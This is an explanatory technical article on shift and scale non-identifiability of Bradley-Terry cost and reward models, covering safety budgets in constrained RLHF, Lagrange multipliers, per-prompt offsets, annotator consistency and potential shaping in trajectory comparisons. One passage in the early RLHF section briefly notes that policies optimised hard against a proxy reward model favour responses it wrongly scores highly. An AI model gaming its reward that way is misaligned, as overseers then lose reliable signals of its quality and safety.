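# Shift and scale non-identifiability of Bradley-Terry cost and reward models

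## Cost models, budgets and pairwise comparisons

In language model training, a cost model is a learned function that scores how harmful a response is. Developers usually fit it to annotators' judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful. These comparisons determine the differences between scores, in a unit that depends on how consistently the annotators chose, but they do not determine the zero point. This gap is called "shift and scale non-identifiability" because statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it under the model's assumptions. The gap makes little difference if a developer only wants to rank responses, but it matters a good deal for a safety budget, which compares an average cost with a fixed number.

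### Policies, reward models and cost models

Cost models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer takes a language model that can already answer questions and trains it further towards responses that people prefer. RLHF takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is a prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and one prompt with one response makes up a complete episode. The policy is therefore the language model itself, viewed as a distribution π(y|x) over the responses it might give. If it is asked the same question a hundred times, it may answer sixty times and refuse forty, and training changes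 those proportions.

To improve a language model (the policy), the training procedure needs a number for each response. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so developers train a reward model on human judgements. The reward model r(x,y) scores how helpful response y is to prompt x, with higher scores meaning better responses. It is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise E[r], the average reward over prompts and the policy's own responses. Most developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy and optimising hard against it favours responses that it wrongly scores highly. The formulas below omit that penalty except where it matters.

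A cost model c(x,y) is the same kind of function for harm, and higher means more harmful. Separate models are used because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which describes the best-known system of this kind, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response complies with a long, well-organised answer, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so an annotator who can give only one overall preference has to decide how to weigh the two, and each annotator does this differently. Asking for the two judgements separately modestly improved agreement between annotators, to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

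### The budget and its multiplier

With both models trained, the developer can ask for the most helpful policy that keeps harm within a limit:

maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ b

The number b is the budget, also called the threshold or the cost limit. This formulation is older than language models. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning work with constrained Markov decision processes, which are ordinary reinforcement-learning problems with added cost functions, each with its own threshold. A policy is feasible if it keeps every cost within its threshold, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest reward.

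The budget limits the average cost of a policy's responses, so a policy can meet it even if some responses have costs well above it, as long as enough others fall below. Dai and colleagues start with a stricter requirement, that every response to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. They drop it because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every response a model could produce.

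This formulation is still used. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on the "standard constrained RLHF objective", and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) generalises it to several constraints, each with its own threshold. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep the language model frozen and apply the same budget by using the reward and cost scores to choose among its candidate responses.

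The usual way to solve a problem like this is to fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L = E[r] − λ(E[c] − b), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost in the combined objective. The bracket is positive when the policy's average cost is above the budget and negative when it is below, so training raises λ in the first case and lowers it in the second.

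For any fixed λ, the term λb is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best, so the policy in effect maximises the average of r − λc. λ is therefore an exchange rate between reward and cost, giving the amount of reward the policy should give up to lower cost by one unit. Chittepu and colleagues call it a shadow price for harmfulness, after the economists' term for the value of relaxing a limit slightly. They also prove that, with the drift penalty back in the objective, the average cost of the best policy never goes up as λ rises. If some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget, they show that the best policy's average cost equals the budget whenever the best λ is above zero. A developer can therefore find λ by binary search, raising it when the resulting policy's average cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under.

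Dai and colleagues update λ during training. They compute the average cost in the bracket as a running average of the cost model's recent raw outputs, and λ goes up or down depending on how that average compares with the budget.

### Why annotators compare

Developers can ask annotators for numbers, such as a rating of each response's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and some do collect ratings. According to Lambert, though, common practice is to train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary information. Asking annotators to judge responses rather than write them is appealing partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

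The case for comparing items instead of rating them is older and comes from food science. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends the method for experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available". His interest began with tests of taste and smell, where judgements are subjective and tasters tire when they have to consider many samples at once. Like flavour, harm has no agreed unit, and one annotator's 6 may well be another's 8, but both can still say which of two responses is worse.

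A pairwise comparison records no absolute judgment of either response. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, since the preferred one only has to be better than the other. Similarly, when annotators compare two replies for harm, the record shows which was worse but not whether both were harmless or both dangerous. Some projects also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers generally reduce these answers to a plain win or loss before training.

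### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from wins and losses to scores, one has to assume something about how people's choices depend on the scores. Nearly all reward and cost models make the assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They were not the first. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on chess in the late 1920s, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently. The model gives each item i a positive worth w_i and sets

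P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

An item of worth 3 thus beats an item of worth 1 three times out of four.

In one example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted pork roasts from hogs raised on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times, which makes thirty comparisons in all. The second diet won twelve, the third won ten and the first won eight. The fitted worths, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33 for the first, second and third diets, so under the model the second diet has a 0.43/(0.43 + 0.25), or about 63%, chance of beating the first. The judges disagreed sharply about the first diet, which won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. As a result, the pooled worths are closer together than the worths fitted to either judge alone.

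Work on language models uses the logarithm of the worth as the score. With c = ln w, the formula for harm becomes

P(y₁ is judged more harmful than y₂) = σ(c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Inverting the formula shows that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(p/(1−p)), so these models measure reward and cost in log-odds. A gap of 0 means that judgements split evenly between the two responses. With a gap of 1, about 73% of judgements go to the higher-scoring response, rising to about 88% with a gap of 2 and about 98% with a gap of 4.

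Hamilton and colleagues collect many derivations of the Bradley-Terry model. One of the simplest, due to the statistician I. J. Good, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If annotators pick A as more harmful than B at odds of 3 to 1, and B as more harmful than C at 2 to 1, they must pick A over C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds for any pair must be the difference between the two items' scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

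Real annotators' choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley found that the model usually fitted his data from food and consumer testing, and that when it failed, one item often had some characteristic that the others lacked. A rival model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, and the two models usually give very similar fits.

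Training applies the formula directly. For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(c(more harmful response) − c(less harmful response))

and the procedure adjusts the cost model to make the total loss over all pairs as small as possible, which is the same as making the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model scores the pair 2 apart in the right order, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores them 2 apart in the wrong order, the loss is about 2.13. Reward models use the identical loss with "more helpful" in place of "more harmful". Nor is the method peculiar to text: *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) includes the same pairwise loss when it learns costs for whole sequences of states and actions.

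### A toy case

An example with one prompt and two possible policy responses shows how these parts fit together.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | +2 | p |
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 1 − p |

The costs differ by 4, so under the Bradley-Terry model raters judge the full answer more harmful in about 98% of comparisons. The rewards differ by 1, so raters judge it more helpful in about 73%.

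Training can change only p. Expected reward is p, and expected cost is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2. With a budget of 0, the constraint is 4p − 2 ≤ 0, so p can be at most 0.5. Since reward grows with p, the best permitted policy gives the full answer half the time. Those responses each have a cost of +2, which is above the budget, but the refusals have a cost of −2 and bring the average down to 0.

The Lagrangian for this case is p − λ(4p − 2), or (1 − 4λ)p + 2λ. If λ is below 1/4, this grows with p, so the policy does best by always answering in full. If λ is above 1/4, it does best by always refusing. At exactly 1/4 the two responses are equally good, and the budget sets p at 0.5. A policy that answers in full 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.6, which is over budget, so λ rises. One that does so 20% of the time has an average cost of −1.2, so λ falls. The value 1/4 is also the exchange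 rate described above. A budget of b permits p up to (b + 2)/4, for any b between −2 and 2, so each extra unit of budget raises the achievable reward by a quarter of a unit.

The example uses costs of +2 and −2, a gap of 4 between them, a budget of 0, a multiplier of 1/4 and a cap of 0.5 on full answers. The annotators only said which response was more harmful and which was more helpful. Which of these numbers could a model have learned from those comparisons?

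## What the comparison likelihood leaves undetermined

In the toy case, the annotators' comparisons determine only the gap of 4 between the cost of the full answer and the cost of the refusal, so costs of 102 and 98 fit the comparisons exactly as well as +2 and −2. Even that gap depends on an assumption about how consistent the annotators were. Both ambiguities follow from the Bradley-Terry formula, so more comparisons of the same kind won't remove them.

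The training loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the annotators' recorded choices. If each outcome of every possible comparison has the same probability under two cost models, the models have the same loss on any dataset, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

### One constant for all scores

Take any cost model c and add the same number k to every score, so that c′(x,y) = c(x,y) + k. For any two responses,

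c′(x,y₁) − c′(x,y₂) = [c(x,y₁) + k] − [c(x,y₂) + k] = c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)

Adding a constant k to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the loss unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. An item's worth w_i is the exponential of its score, so adding k multiplies every worth by e^k, which cancels from w_i / (w_i + w_j). This requires both scores to shift by the same amount. When annotators compare sequences of different lengths and every step has a cost, adding a constant to each step's cost can shift the two totals by different amounts and change the probabilities.

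The constant also cancels during training. A cost model's last layer computes c = v·h + a, where h is the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response, v is a list of weights, and a is a single number called the bias. The loss for one pair is −ln σ(Δ), with

Δ = (v·h₁ + a) − (v·h₂ + a) = v·(h₁ − h₂)

The bias a cancels out of the comparison loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a is zero. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, so training on the comparison loss leaves a at its starting value.

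The average score can still move, because the other parameters affect it too. One step of gradient descent on this pair changes v by η(1 − σ(Δ))(h₁ − h₂), where η is the step size. The score of any other response, with representation h, then changes by η(1 − σ(Δ))(h₁ − h₂)·h. These changes rarely average to zero across responses, so the average score drifts, and the loss does not correct this drift. Two training runs on the same data in different orders can end with nearly the same loss but different offsets.

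Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list two usual ways of resolving the shift ambiguity: make all the scores sum to zero, or set one chosen item's score to zero. Either rule selects one set of scores from many that fit equally well, without adding any information about harm. *Safe RLHF*-style systems need more than such a rule if a score of zero is to mean "acceptable". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a reward model's individual scores have no meaning as probabilities, and advises developers who use them for safety gating (blocking responses based on their scores) to add a separate calibration step.

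### One constant for each prompt

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the added number can differ from prompt to prompt. Let c′(x,y) = c(x,y) + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share x, so f(x) cancels just as k did. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) calls the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason.

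A per-prompt offset can reverse the order of responses to different prompts. The two cost models below are identical except that model B assigns a cost 7 lower to every response to the first prompt.

| Prompt | Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a poison? | Full instructions | 4 | −3 |
| How do I make a poison? | Refusal | 0 | −7 |
| How do I treat a headache? | Advice to exceed the safe dose | 2 | 2 |
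| How do I treat a headache? | Careful advice | −2 | −2 |

Both models predict that annotators will identify the worse response about 98% of the time on each prompt. Model A assigns the poison instructions the highest cost of the four responses, while model B assigns them a lower cost than careful advice about a headache. Comparisons within prompts cannot show that model B is wrong.

In general, the comparisons leave one free constant for each connected component of the comparison graph. In this graph, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that annotators have compared. A connected component consists of all the points that can be reached from one another along the lines. Within a component, fixing one score fixes all the others, because the comparisons determine the difference along each line and the differences add up along a path. No path leads from one component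 to another, so each component keeps its own constant. Fang and colleagues therefore define identifiability relative to the graph. Under their definition, a single rule such as "the scores add up to zero" is enough to fix the scores only if the graph is connected. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), a paper on overfitting in reward models, relies on the same condition.

A dataset with N prompts, two responses to each and no comparisons across prompts has 2N scores. The comparisons determine N differences, which leaves N free constants, one per prompt. Sampling more responses to each prompt enlarges the components of the comparison graph but doesn't connect them. Connecting all N components requires at least N − 1 comparisons across prompts, which still leaves one free constant for the whole dataset.

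### How a network links prompts

This count treats every score as a separate unknown, but a cost model computes all of them with one set of parameters, which partly ties prompts together. Suppose the score has the form u·p(x) + v·q(x,y), where p describes only the prompt, such as its topic, and q describes features that vary between responses, such as whether the response gives working instructions. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is v·(q₁ − q₂), so training can learn v, and what it learns about instructions on one prompt carries over to another. The term u·p(x) cancels, as the bias does, so the gradient with respect to u is zero.

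Costs from different prompts are then comparable to the extent that harm depends on features that vary among responses to the same prompt. The comparisons do not determine any extra harm that comes from the topic alone. Real language models do not separate the two kinds of feature cleanly, and their per-prompt offsets depend on how the network generalises.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) similarly concludes that the classical results still limit what a neural reward model can learn. The model can learn scores only up to a shift, and it can meaningfully compare only items or features that are connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data give no grounds for comparing scores across the two domains.

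*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves a theorem that seems stronger. It concerns a neural network that learns a reward from comparisons, using a fixed numerical representation of each prompt and response. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the representation, that few comparisons have nearly certain outcomes, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones, and its reward differences approach the true differences over most of the representation space. The paper summarises this as convergence to the true reward up to one additive constant.

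The theorem measures average error over pairs like those in the training data. Its setup allows a pair to contain two different prompts, and if such pairs connect the data, the undetermined shift is a single constant. If the two responses in every pair share a prompt x, adding a smooth function f(x) to the learned reward leaves the measured error unchanged, so the theorem cannot rule out such a shift.

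Their bound also loosens as choices become one-sided, because the log-odds change quickly when the choice probability is near 0 or 1. Estimating a 98.2% choice probability as 97.2% lowers the estimated gap from 4 to about 3.5, while an error of the same size near 50% changes it by only 0.04. Comparisons between responses with very different scores show clearly which one scores higher but give a poor estimate of the gap.

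### Comparing across prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that annotators should compare responses to different prompts more often because this would make the labels more accurate. A model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. They prove that randomly pairing responses across prompts increases the average difference in reward if rewards within each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. Under a further mild assumption about how accuracy rises with that difference, the labels are also more accurate on average.

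Sun and colleagues tested the idea as part of more than 12,000 training runs, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and six language models (two sizes of Gemma and one of LLaMA 3, each with and without extra fine-tuning). Existing open-source reward models supplied the labels, with noise added so that between 5% and 38% of them were wrong. To evaluate each newly trained reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, then scored that pick with the original reward model. With 40,000 comparisons, training on pairs from different prompts gave better picks than training on pairs from the same prompt.

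To see where the gain came from, they scored ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. Comparing across prompts helped a great deal with the middle-ranked pairs but made little difference with the best-worst pairs. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in reward as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that ordinary datasets have the same problem.

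These results are evidence that comparing responses across prompts gives better labels. They are weaker evidence about per-prompt offsets, because the offset f(x) doesn't affect which of 500 responses to one prompt is chosen as best. The simulated annotators could also compare any two rewards by subtracting them. People would find it harder to decide whether bad medical advice is more harmful than a racist joke, and the experiment did not test whether they would agree. If they do, their answers join the components and leave only one free constant.

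Sun and colleagues also question whether a reward model needs to learn accurate reward differences. They propose a weaker goal, order consistency, which requires only that the learned reward rank responses in the same order as the true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies this requirement. Order consistency is enough for choosing the best response from a list, but it constrains the reward far less than Bradley-Terry does, because such a transformation can stretch some gaps between rewards and shrink others.

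An alternative to Bradley-Terry is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and use the log-odds of winning as the reward. In experiments, the classifier did better overall, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier's output has a definite zero, at even odds of winning. If the same method were applied to harm, a score of zero would mean that annotators find a response worse than its rivals half the time. That zero would not separate safe responses from harmful ones, because the rivals might all be dangerous or all be harmless.

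### Scale and annotator consistency

Suppose that responses have true costs c and that annotators choose with consistency β:

P(y₁ is judged more harmful than y₂) = σ(β(c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)))

When β is 0, annotators guess. When β is large, they pick the more harmful response almost every time. The temperature is 1/β, so noisy annotators have a high temperature. Multiplying every cost by a positive number s and dividing β by s leaves β(c₁ − c₂) unchanged, so every probability stays the same. The comparisons therefore identify only the product βc.

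Cost models are fitted with β assumed to be 1, which avoids the problem. The comparisons then determine the gaps between scores, and doubling all of a model's scores would change its loss. But the learned gap is the true β times the true gap, and the true β is unknown, so the comparisons don't determine how large a difference in harm a given gap represents. The offset is different because changing it leaves the fitted model's loss the same.

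If the true costs of two responses differ by 2, annotators with β = 1 pick the more harmful one with probability σ(2), or about 88%, and the cost model learns a gap of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Annotators who are half as consistent, with β = 0.5, pick it with probability σ(1), or about 73%, and the cost model learns a gap of 1, even though the responses are the same. A developer who saw only the 73% could not tell whether the annotators were inconsistent or the responses were similarly harmful.

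Sun and colleagues assume that the true rewards of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and calculate how often annotators label a random pair correctly. This accuracy depends only on the product βs. It is 67.5% when β²s² is 1, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10. Doubling the annotators' consistency β has the same effect as doubling the spread s of the rewards, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

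Setting β = 1 is an assumption about noise. In one common derivation, each annotator judges a response by its true score plus a personal error, and the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model in this way, which requires setting the scale of the logistic distribution to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which estimates the weights a person places on several rewards, treats the temperature as another unknown. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper separates them by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which is also a convention.

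Annotators may also be more consistent on some subjects than on others. If they agree readily about weapons but disagree about medical advice, a gap of 2 in the same model's learned cost corresponds to a smaller difference in true harm for weapons than for medical advice.

### The same two facts in economics

Economists encountered both problems long before anyone trained a cost model. In discrete choice theory, a person picks the option with the highest utility, and the researcher sees the choice but not the utilities. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits such models, explains that adding the same constant to every option's utility leaves the choice unchanged, so only differences in utility matter. Multiplying every utility, including the random part that represents unobserved tastes, by the same positive number also leaves the choice unchanged, so the scale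 is arbitrary too.

The usual remedy is normalisation. Economists set the variance of the random part to a fixed number and often set the utility of buying nothing to zero. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, warns that researchers easily forget that such numbers were chosen and treat them as findings. He groups the sets of unknowns that are equivalent under the model and proves that the data can determine a quantity only if it has the same value throughout each group. Market shares meet this condition, but levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare generally do not.

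Gao illustrates the problem with percentages using a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C. The rise is 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin, because each scale has a different zero. A claim that safety training "cut average cost by half" has the same problem if the cost model was trained only on comparisons. By Gao's test, the probability that annotators judge one response worse than another is well defined, but the sign of a cost and a policy's average cost are not.

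In economists' standard model with prices, the offset cancels when they calculate a change in consumer welfare. Dividing by the effect of price then cancels the scale and converts the result into money, a unit from outside the model. Harm comparisons usually lack such a unit, because annotators who compare two harmful responses see nothing equivalent to a price.

### What sets the offset in practice

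Every trained cost model nevertheless produces definite numbers. Where the comparisons leave the offset open, something else in the training procedure settles it, often a penalty on large outputs. Dai and colleagues add the average squared score to the losses of both their reward model and their cost model, in order to stabilise training and help the models generalise. If one adds k to every score, the penalty becomes

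E[(c + k)²] = E[c²] + 2k·E[c] + k²

which is smallest when k = −E[c]. The penalty therefore moves the average training response to zero. The comparison loss is flat in this direction, so even a tiny penalty determines the offset if training runs long enough. A network flexible enough to adjust each prompt separately would go further and give the responses to every prompt an average of zero, whether the prompt asks for poison or for a cake recipe.

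The resulting zero depends on the training responses, not on a standard of safety. A response with a cost of zero is fairly dangerous if the training responses came from a model that complied with most dangerous requests, but mild if they came from a cautious model. Dai and colleagues' reward model has this kind of zero because it learns only from comparisons and the penalty. Their cost model also learns from safety labels, which provide outside information about where zero should be.

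Eisenstein and colleagues use a penalty that acts on the offset alone. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, and those statistics mean nothing if each model has its own f(x). They therefore penalise the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which is smallest when the scores are equally far above and below zero. The identity

c₁² + c₂² = ½(c₁ + c₂)² + ½(c₁ − c₂)²

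shows how this differs from penalising squared outputs. The first term on the right centres the pair, as Eisenstein and colleagues intend. The second shrinks the gap, so a penalty on squared outputs changes the scale too. Another common practice is reward centring, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as subtracting a running mean from the scores. There, zero is the average of whatever responses the model has scored recently.

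### What sets the scale in practice

If 100 annotators judged the same pair and 88 of them chose the same response, the loss would be smallest at a gap of about 2. In most training data, though, each pair has only one label. The loss for that label is 0.018 at a gap of 4 in favor of the chosen response and 0.002 at a gap of 6, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

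Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. If an item wins every comparison, the condition fails and the item's estimated score goes to infinity. When each prompt has two responses and one label, the condition fails for every pair in the dataset.

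The same problem arises for a neural network when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of its parameters orders every training pair correctly. Multiplying the last layer's weights at that setting by a number above 1 widens the score gap in every pair and lowers the loss on each. Training keeps enlarging the scores for as long as it runs. If each response had its own free score, the gap after t steps of size η would be roughly ln(2ηt), so training ten times longer would add about 2.3 to every gap, even though the annotators' judgements had not changed.

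A penalty on squared outputs stops the growth, but the stopping point depends on the penalty's coefficient. For a single pair with one label, balancing the comparison loss against the average squared score gives these gaps:

| Penalty coefficient | Final gap | Choice probability the gap implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 99.7% |

One annotator made one choice in all three cases. The implied rates of agreement come from the developer's setting.

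This result is weaker for large datasets, because annotators contradict one another on similar pairs and a smooth network cannot fit every label separately. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that this smoothness keeps the gaps finite and meaningful. In their simulations, where they knew the true scores, standard Bradley-Terry training recovered some information about the relative sizes of gaps. But other features of the network also affect the gaps. The update to the last layer's weights is proportional to the difference between the two responses' representations, h₁ − h₂, so a pair with similar representations produces only a small change, even when the model has ordered it wrongly. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports that correcting for this distance raises accuracy by more than 5% on average on reasoning questions, where the two responses tend to have similar representations.

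ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' own method, uses further evidence of how strong each preference is. It sorts comparisons by a signal such as how quickly the annotator answered or how many annotators agreed, and trains the model to give larger gaps to stronger preferences. Because response times depend on the person as well as the question, the method can sort each annotator's comparisons separately. In simulations it matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, using annotator agreement raised the RewardBench 2 benchmark score by 3 percentage points. Response times did not help there, and annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" produced a gain of 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

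ResponseRank improves the relative sizes of the gaps but does not set a zero or a unit for the scores. Its artificial item with a fixed score of zero represents a comparison in which neither response is preferable, so a score of zero means no difference between responses rather than no harm. Kaufmann and colleagues measure success by the correlation between true and learned gaps, which stays the same if one doubles every learned score and adds 5.

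## What comparisons of trajectories identify

A language model's answer counts as one action with one cost, but a robot or a game-playing program acts thousands of times, and its safety budget usually limits the total cost of an episode. Annotators compare stretches of its behaviour, often as short videos, and the training procedure has to infer the cost of each step from their judgements. The choice of stretches to compare determines whether the zero point of the per-step cost can also be inferred.

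At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′, at a cost c(s,a,s′). A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of one. The total cost is

G = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where c_t is the cost of step t and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The Bradley-Terry model then applies to the totals of two stretches of behaviour, ζ₁ and ζ₂:

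P(annotators judge ζ₁ more harmful than ζ₂) = σ(β(G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂)))

Here β is the annotators' consistency, as before.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this approach practical for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. The team trained a reward model on those choices to predict a reward for each step. They normalized the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, explaining that the rewards' position was "underdetermined by our learning problem".

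### When an ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test of whether an ambiguity matters for a given purpose. It models a source of data as a function f that maps a reward function R to the unlimited data that R would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. A learner can therefore identify the class of reward functions that would generate the same data, but not which member of that class generated it.

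A use of the reward function sorts them too. Let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute, such as the set of best policies. Two reward functions with the same g are interchangeable for that purpose. The data are good enough if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, the use must never need to separate two functions that the data leave together, which is the condition that Gao applies in economics. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g.

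It follows from the definition that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous, so later processing cannot recover information missing from the data. The definition also implies that combining two data sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone, provided neither is at least as informative as the other. Adding a different kind of judgement can therefore resolve ambiguity that would remain however many judgements of the same kind were collected.

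The paper's theorems concern rewards, but they hold equally for costs, with "more harmful" in place of "better".

### Comparing complete trajectories

Suppose annotators compare complete trajectories as often as anyone likes, and β is known. By Theorem 3.9, their choices determine the cost function up to k-initial potential shaping. (They also reveal nothing about steps that the agent can never reach, which do not affect any policy's cost.) Potential shaping changes each step's cost according to the states at its two ends:

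c′(s,a,s′) = c(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and that number must be 0 at terminal states, where the episode is over. The shaping is k-initial if Φ equals k at every starting state.

Most of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. After n steps,

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

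In a complete trajectory the middle term disappears, either because the episode ends in a state with potential 0 or because γⁿ shrinks towards 0 as the run continues. That leaves G′ = G − k, so every total shifts by the same amount, and the differences between totals and the choice probabilities stay the same.

Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that any change to the cost function that shifts the total cost of every complete trajectory by the same constant must be k-initial shaping, apart from changes to unreachable steps. If several trajectories share the same path to a reachable state and then continue differently, their total costs all shift equally, so the costs of their continuations must also shift equally. That shift depends only on the state and serves as its potential.

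In the following example, an agent told to free up disk space lists the files and then deletes either temporary files or backups. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 1 and the episode ends after the deletion. The potential is 2 at the start, 5 after the listing and 0 at the end.

| | Original cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0 | 3 |
| Delete temporary files | 0 | −5 |
| Delete backups | 6 | 1 |
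| Whole run, temporary files | 0 | −2 |
| Whole run, backups | 6 | 4 |

Both totals fall by 2, so annotators who compare whole runs would make the same choices under either set of costs. But the costs of individual steps are very different. Under the shaped costs, listing the files is worse than deleting the backups, so a developer who used these costs to raise alarms at individual steps would stop the agent at the wrong moment.

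A language model's response can be treated as a one-step trajectory from the prompt x to a terminal state, so shaping reduces to c′ = c − Φ(x). Theorem 3.9 assumes that annotators compare trajectories from different starting states, which forces Φ to be the same at all those states. If they compare only responses to the same prompt, Φ(x) can vary freely between prompts, which produces the per-prompt offset. Physical tasks can have this problem too. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, so a constant that depends on that arrangement cancels from every comparison.

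### Comparing fragments of any length

Fragments give much more information. By Theorem 3.8, if annotators compare all possible fragments and β is known, their choices determine the cost of every possible step exactly, with no offset and no unknown scale. The proof needs only one comparison for each step. It sets the step against an empty fragment, in which the agent is in state s and nothing happens. An empty sum is 0, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives

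c(s,a,s′) = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that annotators judge the step more harmful than the empty fragment.

The disk example shows how this removes the freedom to reshape costs. With β = 1, annotators comparing the two single steps would judge deleting the backups worse than listing the files about 99.8% of the time under the original costs, but only 12% of the time under the shaped ones. Comparisons between single steps therefore rule out the shaped costs. They don't rule out a constant added to every step, because it cancels when one step is compared with another. Comparing a step with the empty fragment reveals the constant, because the empty fragment has no steps to add it to.

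Adding a step x to the end of an n-step fragment changes its total by γⁿc(x), so comparing a clip with a longer version of itself gives the same information as comparing a clip with a blank video. Either way, annotators have to decide whether something happening is worse than nothing happening. This comparison works much like an absolute judgement of the step, and it sets the zero point of c. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of Theorem 3.8 to the "very flexible comparisons" that it permits.

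### What the annotators' mistakes reveal

Theorems 3.8 and 3.9 recover distances between costs because the logistic formula relates the annotators' error rate to the gap in cost. Errors become rarer as the gap grows, so the error rate measures the gap. If annotators never erred, their choices would reveal only the order of the costs.

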